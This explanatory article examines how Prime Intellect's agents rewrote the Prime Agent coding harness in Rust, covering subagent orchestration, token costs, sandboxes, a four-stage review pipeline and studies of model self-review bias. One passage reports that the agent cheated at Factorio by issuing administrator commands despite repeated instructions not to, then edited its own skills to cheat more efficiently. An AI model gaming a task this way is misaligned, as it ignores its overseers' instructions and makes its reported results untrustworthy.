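# How Prime Intellect's AI agents rewrote Prime Agent in Rust

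## What Prime Intellect announced

On 9 October 2026 Prime Intellect, an AI company in San Francisco, released a new version of Prime Agent, an open-source program that AI models use to write and edit software. Earlier versions were written in TypeScript, a programming language with origins in web development. The new one is in Rust, which programmers tend to choose when speed and memory matter. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) report in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* that Prime Agent did the rewriting itself. Over two weeks it directed more than 2,000 AI agents, which wrote the Rust code, reviewed it and tested it against the old version. The release also added a beta version for Windows and installation through Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs.

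Products of this kind are built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model's input and output are divided into tokens, which are slightly shorter than a word on average, and providers usually charge by the token. Running a trained model to get output is called inference.

A model alone cannot open a file or run a test. It needs a harness, which is ordinary software that sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions it requests, feeds back the results and keeps the history. *Prospero* (2026), an independent programmer's introduction to a home-made harness, summarizes the idea as "curl glued to `popen()`", meaning a standard tool for sending network requests joined to a standard function for running commands. An agent is a model that uses a harness to act, read the result and act again until the job is finished.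 Some harnesses let an agent start other agents, called subagents, to do several things at once or to keep the details of a side job out of its own working memory.

Prime Agent is a harness, the software around a model. It contains no model and can work with many, so rewriting it does not change the models.

Porting a program means rewriting it in another language so that it does the same things. Translating line by line seldom gets far, because languages handle memory, errors and simultaneous tasks differently, and the libraries a program uses in one language may have no equivalent in the other. Porting has one large advantage over writing a new program, which is that developers can run the old version for comparison, and any difference in behavior is probably a bug.

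### The company and its interest in the project

Prime Intellect sells most of the resources the rewrite used. It rents out computing power, runs models for customers, helps them train their own, and provides sandboxes, which are isolated, disposable environments where code can run without harming anything outside. According to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026), the company's main business is a cloud platform that specialises in customising existing open models, which developers often do instead of training one from scratch. Prime Intellect calls the whole range its "Open Superintelligence Stack". Its pitch is that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, lets ordinary companies do a kind of training that used to need the resources of a few large laboratories.

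According to Axios' *pro rata premium first look* (2026), Prime Intellect raised $130 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion. Radical Ventures led the round, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell joined. In a funding post copied on Intel Capital's site, the company says it has more than 6,000 customers and reached annualised revenue above $100 million in under a year.

The rewrite is therefore an advertisement as well as an engineering project. The agents ran on the company's own inference service and compiled their code in its sandboxes, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the work served as a stress test of both. The company also has a competitive reason to want such a demonstration. In *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, Palazzolo places it among the "neoclouds", newer firms that rent out computing for AI, and describes them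 as trying to stand out in a very crowded market for running open models. Most software teams would treat 200 billion tokens as an expense to reduce, but Prime Intellect sells tokens and featured the number in the second paragraph of its announcement. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but their size is a poor measure of how much work the job needed.

### Prime Agent before the rewrite

Prime Agent began as a fork, or separately developed copy, of an open-source coding agent called Pi. Pi's page on the code-sharing site GitHub describes a toolkit with a common interface to different models, an agent loop and a program for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Pi's MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code if they keep the licence notice attached.

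Terminal Trove's *Prime Agent*, an entry in a directory of terminal programs, dates the first release to 8 May 2026. According to NewReleases' *github PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.0.1*, a copy of that version's release note, Prime Intellect replaced Pi's separate tools for reading, writing and searching files with a single tool. This tool is a persistent Python process (the kernel) in which the model can run any code and keep its variables between steps. The company also added subagents that the model can start from its Python code, and a command for setting long-running goals. The note mentions a private release pipeline, so the May version was probably for the company's staff and perhaps a few others.

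The public launch followed on 5 August, also under an MIT licence. In the launch post, *Prime Agent*, Prime Intellect argues that most harnesses suit an earlier generation of models. Their tools and instructions are fixed, and they shorten the conversation history when it grows too long, so a capable model spends effort working around these limits. Prime Agent instead gives the model a programming environment where it can start a subagent with a function call and access the full history as data. A background program, the daemon, keeps sessions running after the user closes the window and passes messages between agents. The user can also ask the agent to revise its notes, skills and subagent descriptions based on past sessions, which is why the company calls the harness self-improving.

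That freedom makes Prime Agent less safe to run. E2B, another seller of sandboxes, warns in its documentation that Prime Agent never asks for approval. It runs the model's code with all the permissions of the person who started it. Prime Intellect itself recommends running it inside a sandbox.

The launch post included test results, a few of which are relevant to the rewrite two months later. In one test, EmulatorBench, an agent must write an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console, from scratch in Rust, using a specification and a set of diagnostic tests. This is similar to porting a program. Using the open model GLM-5.2, Prime Agent averaged a score of 0.208 over 16 emulators, while Pi with the same model scored zero. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Prime Agent reached 0.275. These scores are low, although Prime Intellect reports that its agent reproduced two consoles, the Sega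 Genesis and the Game Boy Color. Unlike the agents that rewrote Prime Agent, the agents in this test had no working program to consult, which probably made a great difference.

Prime Agent beat Pi on eight of the nine long tasks in the same set when both ran GLM-5.2. It also won six of the nine against each of the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models, some by small margins. The company ran all these comparisons itself.

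The post also reports that Prime Agent cheated at Factorio, a game about building factories, which the company had it play for a production score. The agent found that it could send administrator commands to the game and place finished resources straight into its machines. It did so despite a recurring message telling it not to cheat, and then revised its own skills to cheat more efficiently. The Rust project could carry a similar risk, because it gave a very large number of agents automatic checks to pass, and agents sometimes meet a target in ways their makers did not intend.

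### The model that did most of the work

Most of the tokens in the rewrite came from GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Models in the GLM series are usually called *open-weight*, meaning that the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, amid debate over whether open models with strong hacking skills are too dangerous to release. Z.ai did publish the weights of a 320-billion-parameter variant, GLM-5.3 Flash, under an MIT licence. Prime Intellect offered the full GLM-5.3 through its own inference service, so it presumably had the weights by the second half of September, whether from a public release or by arrangement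 with Z.ai.

The same article reports that GLM-5.3, at its highest setting, completed 34.5 percent of the tasks on Code Bench, a programming test that Z.ai designed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 39.5 percent and its Claude Opus 4.8 completed 29.5 percent. GLM-5.3 used about 75,000 tokens per task, roughly a third more than Fable 5. A developer's own test deserves some suspicion, but the result puts GLM-5.3 near the strong closed models of mid-2026 and a little behind the best of them. That suits Prime Intellect, whose business depends on customers believing that open models are good enough for serious work.

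### The claims and the dates

The announcement makes five main claims:

- Prime Agent rewrote itself from end to end in two weeks, with more than 2,000 agents, more than 10,000 sandboxes and over 200 billion tokens.
- The human work lay mainly in setting up automatic checks, which then allowed the company to cut back on human review.
- Those checks compared the Rust version with the TypeScript version in several ways, to make sure that no features went missing.
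- The new version runs faster and uses fewer resources than most other coding harnesses.
- The code is easier to maintain, and the redesign made room for Windows support and for keeping a crash in one session away from the others.

The exact dates of the "two weeks" are unclear. A chart of the recorded agent sessions is time-stamped 1 October. It covers both the writing of the Rust code and the later speed tuning, and its totals are slightly above the round numbers in the text, so both stages were apparently complete by then. If the two weeks ended that day, the agents started around 17 September, about six weeks after the public launch and a little over three weeks before the release.

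The last eight days are less clear. Thomas and colleagues write that the automatic checks did not catch everything, and that the company found most of the remaining bugs and differences by using the new version internally. Those discoveries led to more work on missing features, reliability and the look of the interface. This phase may have filled the eight days, begun before 1 October or continued after the release, and it is unclear how agents and people divided the work. Somebody also had to build the checks before the agents could rely on them, and it is unclear whether the two weeks include that time. The safest reading is that the main body of agents ran for two weeks and the whole job probably took longer.

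Nearly everything known about the rewrite comes from Prime Intellect. Terminal Trove and E2B describe the product without measuring it, and Terminal Trove still lists the language as TypeScript. No outside group appears to have published a test of the Rust version. The closest thing to independent support is a complaint about the problem the rewrite set out to solve. Three weeks after the release, the programmer behind *Prospero* wrote that most harnesses use web technology and take up gigabytes of memory for a simple job. While agents were running long tests designed to make other programs crash, the operating system would run short of memory and shut down the harness, and the programmer would find hours later that nothing had got done. The complaint is about harnesses in general and comes from someone offering a rival, but it suggests that memory use matters to people outside Prime Intellect.

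Thomas and colleagues credit Prime Agent with more than 300,000 downloads and over 8 trillion tokens between August and October. The download count can exceed the number of users, since one person may install a program several times and automated systems install it too. It is not obvious how the company calculated the token total, because users can connect Prime Agent to more than 20 outside model providers and the first version removed the telemetry that Pi had sent on installation and update. Later versions may have restored some form of counting. If the 8 trillion includes the company's own use, the rewrite alone accounts for between 2 and 3 percent of it.

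Outsiders can check the finished program much more easily than the account of how it was made, because the code is open and anyone can run the old and new versions side by side and time them. Checking the number of agents, the tokens they used and the amount of human help they had would require the company's session records. Pi's project page includes a request for people who use coding agents on open-source work to publish their sessions, including failures, and Pi's author regularly does so. Similar records from the Rust project would let other people check these figures themselves.

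## How one agent started and directed two thousand others

The model in a Prime Agent session does everything by running Python code in the session's kernel. It calls one function to shorten its own history, another to send a message, and another, named `rlm`, to start an agent. `rlm` takes a description of a task in plain English.

A call to `rlm` opens a new session for a subagent, with its own model, kernel and conversation history. The call returns as soon as the harness has accepted the task, without waiting for the subagent to do the work. It returns only a handle, a small object that identifies the subagent. The answer comes later, as a message.

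Prime Intellect gives a short example in the launch post, in which a parent agent needs to learn about two parts of a program. Cut down slightly, it reads:

```
auth = await rlm("Summarize the authentication flow...", name="auth-expert")
api = await rlm("Summarize the updated HTTP API layer...", name="http-expert")
```

The top line starts a subagent named `auth-expert` to study how the program checks who its users are. The bottom line starts `http-expert` to study how the program answers web requests. The parent is free to do something else while both subagents work. In the example, it then sends `http-expert` a message asking it to look at error handling too. When a subagent finishes, it sends its summary to its parent, and the text appears in the parent's conversation as new input.

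Both full task descriptions end with a request to reply when done. This matters because if a subagent finished without sending a message, its parent would have only a handle and would have to check on it.

Two subagents take two lines of code, but fifty would take hardly more, since the model can put the call inside a loop.

### The paper behind the function

`rlm` is short for Recursive Language Model. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed the method for a different problem, text too long for a model to read. (Alex Zhang later helped write Prime Agent's technical report.) A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and its answers often get worse well before the window is full. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary. Compaction fails when the task depends on a detail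 that the summary left out.

In the recursive method, the harness stores the long text as a variable in a Python process instead of putting it in the model's context window. It gives the model only the text's length, its opening and a way to access the rest. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece, storing the answers in more variables. The harness adds only a short extract of the printed output to the model's history, so the window fills slowly. The loop ends when the model puts its result into a variable named `Final`. Because the result is a variable, it can be longer than what the model could write in one go.

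Many harnesses already let a model delegate, but the model has to write out each request in full, so in practice it delegates only a few tasks. Zhang and colleagues instead have the model delegate from inside code, so a three-line loop can send every page of a long document to a separate call.

They tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its calls. One test consists of questions about pairs of entries in a long list, which require comparing nearly every entry with every other. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, and the recursive version scored 58. Another test consists of research questions about a set of a thousand documents, which total between 6 and 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can accept. GPT-5 alone therefore scored zero, while the recursive version answered 91.3 percent of the questions correctly at an average cost of 99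 cents each.

OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored slightly higher on the documents, 94 percent, when the researchers put the text in a file it could search. Much of the benefit seems to come from keeping the text outside the context window. The recursive calls help most when the answer depends on almost every line.

Subagents can start subagents of their own, but the evidence on whether they should is mixed. With three levels instead of one, GPT-5's score on the pairs test rose from 58 to 76. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, did better on the document questions with more levels, but its score fell from 48 to 32 on a test of adding up facts across a long list. The model often wrote code with syntax errors, which could spread further with each extra level. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, reports that deeper recursion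 led to redundant calls, long delays and a sharp increase in token use.

The default limit was one level of subagents until Prime Intellect raised it to two, according to the release note *prime-agent v0.8.1*. The chart of the Rust project shows three levels below the parent agent, so the team exceeded both defaults.

The paper is good evidence that a model can split up a long reading job by writing code, but weaker evidence for what Prime Intellect did with the idea. The calls in the experiments ran one after another, and by default each was a single question to a model that had no Python process of its own. A Prime Agent subagent is a full session that may last for hours, runs alongside others and remains available for further instructions. Parts of a program also depend on one another in ways that pages of a document do not. Two agents that misread the same page do limited damage, but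 two agents that make different assumptions about a shared data format can each write good code that fails when combined.

### Messages, memory and the daemon

The daemon queues every message between agents until the recipient is ready to read it. An agent can message only its parent, its own subagents and its siblings (the other subagents of the same parent). Prime Intellect calls this group the "nuclear family" and says the restriction is meant to stop unrelated sessions from interfering with one another.

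In a large project, the rule also means that an agent three levels below the root agent cannot write to it directly. Its reports have to pass through two other agents, either of which may shorten them or leave something out. This limits how much detail takes up room in the root agent's context window, but a problem at the bottom may reach the root agent late or sound less serious than it is.

A parent can also check on its subagents without interrupting them. According to Prime Intellect's technical report, a function returns a subagent's status and a preview of its recent messages. People can browse the whole tree of sessions on screen, open any session, read its history and type an instruction.

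A session is *running* while its model or code is working, *idle* when it is loaded but waiting, and *inactive* when it exists only on disk. To save memory, the daemon can unload a subagent that has been idle for 30 minutes. If the subagent gets a message later, the daemon reloads it and the conversation continues. This makes it practical to keep an agent that finished days ago and ask it about its part of the program, which takes less effort than briefing a new one.

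Reloading works because each session continually saves its history to a file, along with a snapshot of its Python variables. Some things are lost, such as programs running in the background, and the agent has to restart them. The same files help after a crash. In another release note, *prime-agent v0.3.0*, Prime Intellect reports moving each top-level agent and all its descendants into a separate worker process, which the daemon can rebuild if it fails. The note also lists a fix for subagent counters that flickered or vanished during large parallel runs, so someone had evidently been trying such runs.

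There remains the problem of keeping an agent going for days. A model left to itself tends to stop when it reaches a natural pause, whether or not the job is done. Prime Agent has three ways to prevent this:

- A *goal* is an objective that the harness keeps putting back in front of the agent until the agent declares it complete.
- A *heartbeat* is a message that arrives on a schedule, for example every hour, with a reminder to check on subagents.
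- In *autonomous mode* the harness runs a test whenever the agent tries to finish, and sends it back to work with the output if the test fails.

A root agent that worked for two weeks probably relied on at least one of them. It presumably also ran on the old TypeScript version of Prime Agent, at least at first, because the Rust version did not exist yet.

It is slightly uncertain whether only one agent was in charge. Thomas and colleagues describe a single root agent that divided the work, monitored every task, merged the results and discussed priorities with the staff. But they also write of "orchestrators" in the plural. Their chart shows one agent surrounded by 2,209 others partly because, as its caption explains, it merges the planning agents and "fleet coordinators" into the central parent. The project also ran on two machines, and the daemon communicates through a local socket, a channel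 between programs on the same machine. The most likely arrangement is therefore one coordinating agent on each machine, with the root agent or the staff coordinating between them.

### What the agent count includes

The chart divides the project into two stages. The figures in the last column come from dividing tokens by agents.

| Stage | Agents | Tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the Rust version | 1,981 | 192.99 billion | 97 million |
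| Tuning its performance | 228 | 35.70 billion | 157 million |
| Both | 2,209 | 228.70 billion | 104 million |

The announcement's figures of 2,000 agents and 200 billion tokens include the tuning as well as the port. The port alone used slightly fewer of each, but the difference is too small to matter much.

Only some of these 1,981 agents wrote code, because the writing stage also includes planning and feedback. Every task passed through four agents, one of which wrote the code. If each task had four new agents, they handled roughly 500 tasks.

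The more important qualification is that the count includes every agent that ever worked on the project, and most of them had finished long before the end. Thomas and colleagues ran them on two rented machines that each supported "over 100" subagents at once. That suggests a little over 200 were working at the busiest times, about a tenth of the total. If both machines had been full for the entire two weeks, the average agent would have been active for about 30 hours. The machines surely were not always full, so the true average is probably lower.

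An earlier Prime Agent project had an even wider gap between the total number of subagents and the number active at once. In a seven-day run of the factory game Factorio, using Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the root agent started 633 subagents in 149 batches, but no more than seven were ever active at the same time.

The agents exchanged 16,758 messages, or about 7.6 each. At least one of those would normally be the final report to the parent, and the rest would be corrections, questions and follow-up instructions. That is one message for every 13.6 million tokens, so the agents spent nearly all their effort on their own tasks. They presumably had less to discuss than a team inventing a new product, because much of what one agent needed from another was already in the code, and the original program settled most questions about how things should behave.

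### Why the token total is so large

Over 14 days, 228.7 billion tokens averages out to about 189,000 a second. Split among 200 agents, that is more than 900 tokens a second each, far faster than a large model normally writes, so most of the tokens cannot have been new text.

Most of the tokens were almost certainly old text that the model had to process again. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each time an agent takes a step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the instructions, the code the agent has run and its output. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens that takes 1,000 steps therefore processes 100 million tokens, of which it might have written only a few hundred thousand. That total is almost exactly the average in the Rust project.

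If the history grows from nothing, the sum looks slightly different. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), which describes agents turning a textbook into formal mathematics, uses a simple formula for it. Suppose there are *N* agents, each agent takes *T* turns, and each turn adds *m* tokens to the history. The input on the first turn is *m* tokens, on the second 2*m*, on the third 3*m*, and so on, which gives a total of

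*C* = *N* × *m* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2.

The total number of tokens an agent processes grows with the square of the number of turns, so an agent that takes twice as many turns processes about four times as many tokens. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, which is a reasonable guess, an agent in the Rust project would reach the average of 97 million after about 440 turns. Its history would then hold 440,000 tokens, each processed about 220 times on average.

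GLM-5.3 could handle a history of that length. vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, a guide to running the model, lists a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. Compaction would have shortened many of the histories, so the real pattern was probably between steady growth and a constant length.

Thomas and colleagues give only the totals, but several other projects have published a breakdown. Providers reuse their processing of text that a model has already seen, which is called caching, and they record the reused tokens separately. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), cached tokens cost the least, fresh input costs more, and output costs the most because the model has to produce it one token at a time.

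- *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that cached text made up 94.75 percent of all tokens in a set of recorded coding sessions. Output came to 0.36 percent. For each token the model wrote, it read 260 from the cache.
- *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) covers a company that ran a GLM model on its own hardware. The cache supplied 86.4 percent of the input, and the model wrote about 5 million tokens against 900 million that it read.
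- Simon Willison (2026), who writes a weblog on programming and AI, gives figures for the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to Rust. Agents read 72 billion tokens from the cache and 5.9 billion fresh, and wrote 690 million. Output was just under 0.9 percent of the total.

The Bun port is the closest match, since it was also a large translation into Rust by many agents. If the output share in Prime Intellect's project was in the same range as in these three, the agents wrote between 0.7 and 1.7 billion tokens during the writing stage, an average of 350,000 to 860,000 per agent. That total would include the model's private reasoning, plans, reviews, messages and discarded drafts, as well as the code.

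The token total is therefore a poor measure of both cost and useful work. A project could double its total by letting conversations run longer before shortening them. It could also pay much more for the same total if the cache stopped working. The cache can reuse text only as long as the beginning of the conversation stays the same, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that reuse fell to 1 percent or less in applications that rearranged their input at every step. Prime Agent normally adds to the end of a conversation, so the cache can reuse the earlier text, but each compaction replaces the beginning with new text that the model must process from scratch.

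Splitting a long job among many agents also reduces the total number of tokens processed, because each agent rereads a shorter history. If a job takes 4,400 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a single agent would process about 9.7 billion tokens, and its history would grow to more than four times what GLM-5.3 can hold. Ten agents doing 440 turns each would process a little under 1 billion tokens in total. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about long tasks.

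Delegating does not always reduce token use. On two of the test sets in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, the agents that could delegate used far more tokens than a single agent, because the single agent had learned only short, simple strategies and the others did more work. Each new subagent also has to learn its part of the job before it can start. In the Rust project this meant reading the relevant TypeScript, and if four agents handled each task, all four probably read much of the same code.

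### Two small machines and ten thousand sandboxes

The two machines had eight processor cores each, about as many as a good laptop, and together ran more than 200 agents. They could run so many because the model, which requires the most computation, ran elsewhere on Prime Intellect's inference service. The local machines only had to send requests, keep the Python kernels open and pass messages along. An agent waiting for the model's reply needs memory but hardly any processing power.

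Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used the same kind of arrangement to build an experimental web browser called FastRender with agents. A member of the project told Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with about 300 on each large machine. That is roughly ten times as many simultaneous agents as in Prime Intellect's project, which also used about 2,000 agents in total.

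Before a Rust program can run, however, a compiler has to check the source code and translate it into machine instructions, which can keep every core busy for minutes if the program is large. Comparing the old and new versions means starting both and running them through the same actions. Thomas and colleagues write that a few dozen agents doing such jobs at once would overwhelm any single machine. With 16 cores and 200 agents, most of the agents would have spent their time waiting.

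The company therefore built tools that let an agent send a heavy job to a sandbox and get back the result. A hundred agents can then compile at the same time without slowing each other down. Each sandbox also starts clean, so code can't pass its tests only because of a file or setting left over from earlier work, as it might on a shared machine.

Thomas and colleagues put the number of sandboxes at more than 10,000, or between four and five per agent and about 30 an hour for two weeks. In a separate post, one author mentioned only "hundreds". The two figures are compatible if hundreds were open at once and the larger number counts every sandbox used during the project. Sandboxes are disposable, and an agent may open a new one to test each change, so 10,000 sandboxes is less remarkable than 10,000 computers would be.

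## How each task was planned, written, reviewed and merged

Some parts of Prime Agent rely on others, so agents could not start on everything at once. For example, an agent writing the screen that lists sessions would have to guess what a session is if no other agent had settled that yet. Subagents therefore worked out which parts of the old program depended on which. The root agent then handed out tasks in an order called a topological sort, where each task comes after everything it needs.

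### Putting the tasks in order

The table below is a simplified illustration that uses parts of this kind of program.

| Task | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| Shared types | Nothing |
| Daemon protocol | Shared types |
| Terminal interface | Shared types |
| Saving sessions to disk | Shared types |
| Requests to model providers | Shared types |
| Daemon | Daemon protocol, saving sessions, requests to providers |
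| Complete program | Terminal interface, daemon |

The shared types define the data that every part uses, such as a session or a message. The daemon protocol is the set of messages that the daemon exchanges with connected programs.

To sort the list, you find a task that doesn't depend on any unfinished task, put it next in the order, and repeat. At the start, only the shared types qualify. Once they are done, four agents can do the next four tasks in parallel. The daemon comes after those, and the complete program comes last. If every task took a day, one agent would need seven days and four agents would need four. A fifth agent wouldn't help, because the longest chain has four tasks that must be done in sequence.

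Thomas and colleagues report that in the Rust version, the shared types are the only other part of the program that the terminal interface depends on, even though it displays what the daemon sends. This makes the code easier to change later and lets agents work on the interface and the daemon protocol at the same time.

The method fails if two parts each need the other, because neither can go first. TypeScript files can import each other in a circle, but Cargo, Rust's build tool, doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates, the separately compiled units of a Rust program. The agents therefore had to break any circle that would have spanned more than one crate.

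There were roughly 500 tasks, and the two machines had room for about 200 agents. They could be full only when the task order allowed many tasks to be worked on at once. The early days were probably the least busy, because all other work had to wait for a few shared parts.

Doing the tasks in a good order does not stop a mistake in the shared types from spreading to everything built on them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by the Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026), measured how much this matters by turning the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request starts from the code left by the previous ones. Ten models worked through the chains without feedback, and hidden tests checked whether each request had succeeded. On average, the models completed 95 percent of requests given one at a time, but only 51 percent of the chains. GLM-5.3,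 the main model in the Rust project, also completed 51 percent.

Much of the loss came from mistakes that the agents had not noticed. GLM-5.3 completed 93.2 percent of requests when the code they built on worked, 86.6 percent when one earlier request had failed, and 82.9 percent when three or more had. When the earlier code was correct, it hardly mattered who had written it. GLM-5.3 succeeded 92.8 percent of the time when building on its own verified code and 93.4 percent when building on code by human developers.

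That drop is partly because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. But across the models, the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the code they built on was correct. Many of the projects were small, and the agents had no finished program to copy, so the exact numbers would not apply to Prime Agent. They are still a good reason to check each task before other tasks build on it, as Prime Intellect did.

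### One feature and its four agents

Every task went through a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a verifier. In a hypothetical example, the TypeScript version has a `/rename` command that changes a session's title.

The planner reads the TypeScript code and writes down what the command does. The command trims spaces from both ends of the title, rejects an empty title, cuts long ones to 40 characters and updates every open window. The planner also chooses the check, which is to rename a session in both versions of the program and compare the screens.

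The implementer writes the Rust code in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project's files. Hundreds of agents can each use their own worktree to change the same file without interfering with each other. When the command seems to work, the implementer submits a pull request.

The reviewer reads the pull request looking for mistakes and notices that the implementer measured the title with Rust's standard length function, which counts bytes. The TypeScript equivalent usually counts an accented letter as one unit, but in Rust it takes two bytes. The new version would therefore cut some French titles too early, and it would crash if the cut fell in the middle of a letter. The planner's check would not have caught this because it used a short English title. The reviewer sends the pull request back with an explanation.

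The implementer fixes the problem and the reviewer approves the new version. The verifier then opens a fresh sandbox and tries to compile the code, but the build fails. The implementer had left a new file out of the pull request, so the code worked only in the implementer's worktree. After one more correction, everything passes and the root agent merges the change.

### The rules for moving between stages

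Thomas and colleagues describe this process as a finite state machine, which means that a task is always in one of a fixed set of stages and that rules determine where it can go next:

- *Waiting* → *planning*, when every task it needs has been merged.
- *Planning* → *writing*, when the specification and the check are ready.
- *Writing* → *review*, when the implementer submits a pull request.
- *Review* → *writing*, if the reviewer finds a fault.
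- *Review* → *verification*, if the reviewer approves.
- *Verification* → *writing*, if the code does not compile or fails a check.
- *Verification* → *merged*, if everything passes.

The task order implies the waiting stage. Thomas and colleagues write only that a change had to pass both review and verification, so it is unclear whether review came first or the two ran in parallel. They write that they are now building the pattern into Prime Agent so that users can define a process once and reuse it. The root agent therefore probably had to apply the rules itself during the port.

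These rules allow a task to go back and forth between writing and review forever, and the company does not explain how it prevented that. The obvious remedy is to limit attempts and then pass the task to a person or a stronger model. The task may also need to go back to the planner, because if the planner misread the TypeScript, correct code will fail the check every time. The published process has no step for writing a new specification after a failed check.

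Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that the limit could be fairly low. They repeatedly told two models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, that their work had failed verification, without saying why. The models had repaired about 30 percent of their failures after one round and 54 to 59 percent after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without explanation. Prime Intellect's agents sent their findings back with each rejection, which should have saved many rounds.

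A reviewer told to find faults will also report some in correct code. In an experiment from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 300 short programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones, but it rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18 percent. A few tasks could get stuck, because a reviewer that objects to something once will probably object to it again. If reviews were independent, a correct program would be wrongly rejected five times in a row only about once in 5,000 times.

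Unnecessary rejections seem mainly to waste time and tokens. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, the code still passed after about 98 percent of the resulting repairs. It therefore makes sense for a reviewer to be too strict rather than too lenient, but only up to a point. Rejecting half of all correct work removed most of the benefit of having a check.

Another problem with parallel work is that two changes can each be correct but fail when combined. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, detects when two agents have edited the same lines, but not when one agent changes a function to return milliseconds while another writes code that expects seconds. Both pull requests pass their checks, and the program breaks once the root agent merges them.

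The usual solution is to merge changes one at a time and rerun the checks on the combined code before each merge. Thomas and colleagues don't say whether they did this, but they had time to, since 500 tasks in two weeks averages one merge every 40 minutes. The problem was much harder for Cursor's browser project, whose agents made thousands of commits (saved changes) an hour, according to Willison's interview. That left at most a few seconds per commit, which is usually too short even to compile a large program.

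### Are agents biased about their own code?

Prime Intellect used separate agents to write and check code because it believed an agent is biased when evaluating code it wrote. There is good evidence of such a bias, though its size varies widely between models. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated identical output, including code changes, as more correct when it was presented as their own.

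Cuadron and Gupta tested this question by collecting 109 wrong pieces of code from each of ten models and pairing each piece with correct code that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all the code without knowing who had written it, and could run tests. The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong code, but 37 to 52 percent of other models' wrong code. They were also much less likely to reject their own correct code.

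GLM-5.3 accepted 98 percent of its own wrong code and 94 percent of the wrong code it hadn't written. It was slightly biased toward its own work, but the larger problem is that it approved almost everything. No model did well, since the lenient ones accepted at least 77 percent of the wrong code and the strict ones rejected at least 41 percent of the correct code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19 percent of pairs.

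These were difficult cases because whoever wrote each faulty piece had tested it and believed it was finished. Prime Intellect's reviewers were told to look for faults and had an original program that defined what the code should do, so they probably caught more. Even so, I would trust the verifier more than the reviewer, because the verifier reached its verdict by running the program.

The bias may also come more from style than from authorship. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two solutions to the same short programming exercise. Claude Haiku picked its own solution over DeepSeek's 75 percent of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, picked Claude's about 64 percent of the time. But Claude mostly favored documentation, and when only one solution included a written description of the code, it chose that one 84 percent of the time. Claude's preference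 for its own work disappeared once the researchers gave all the code a uniform style.

Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model often does write the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference, where a model prefers its own wrong answer, persists mainly on tasks the model is bad at. Those are also the tasks where review matters most.

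### The unnamed second model

The reviewer ran on a different model from the implementer, but Thomas and colleagues do not name that model. One of the company's researchers described the whole project as powered by GLM-5.3, which is hard to reconcile with the use of a second model unless the description was imprecise.

A second model could have done the reviewing, though the token figures limit how much it was used. The announcement attributes more than 200 billion of the recorded 228.7 billion tokens to GLM-5.3, so other models can have used at most about 29 billion. If a quarter of the agents in the writing stage were reviewers and each used an average number of tokens, they would have needed about 48 billion. But reviewing a change usually takes fewer steps than writing it, so the reviewers could well have used less than 29 billion. If there was a second model, it might have been closely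 related to GLM-5.3, such as GLM-5.3 Flash, which accepted 90 percent of the wrong code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

The choice of reviewer matters because a weak reviewer can make good code worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review their own or each other's work. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit a final version.

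| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's solutions and broke 13 that had worked. It did improve its own drafts, so a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes. Prime Intellect's arrangement was safer in one respect, because the reviewer only reported problems and left the fixes to the implementer. The verifier also had to approve the result.

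A different model helps most if it makes different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

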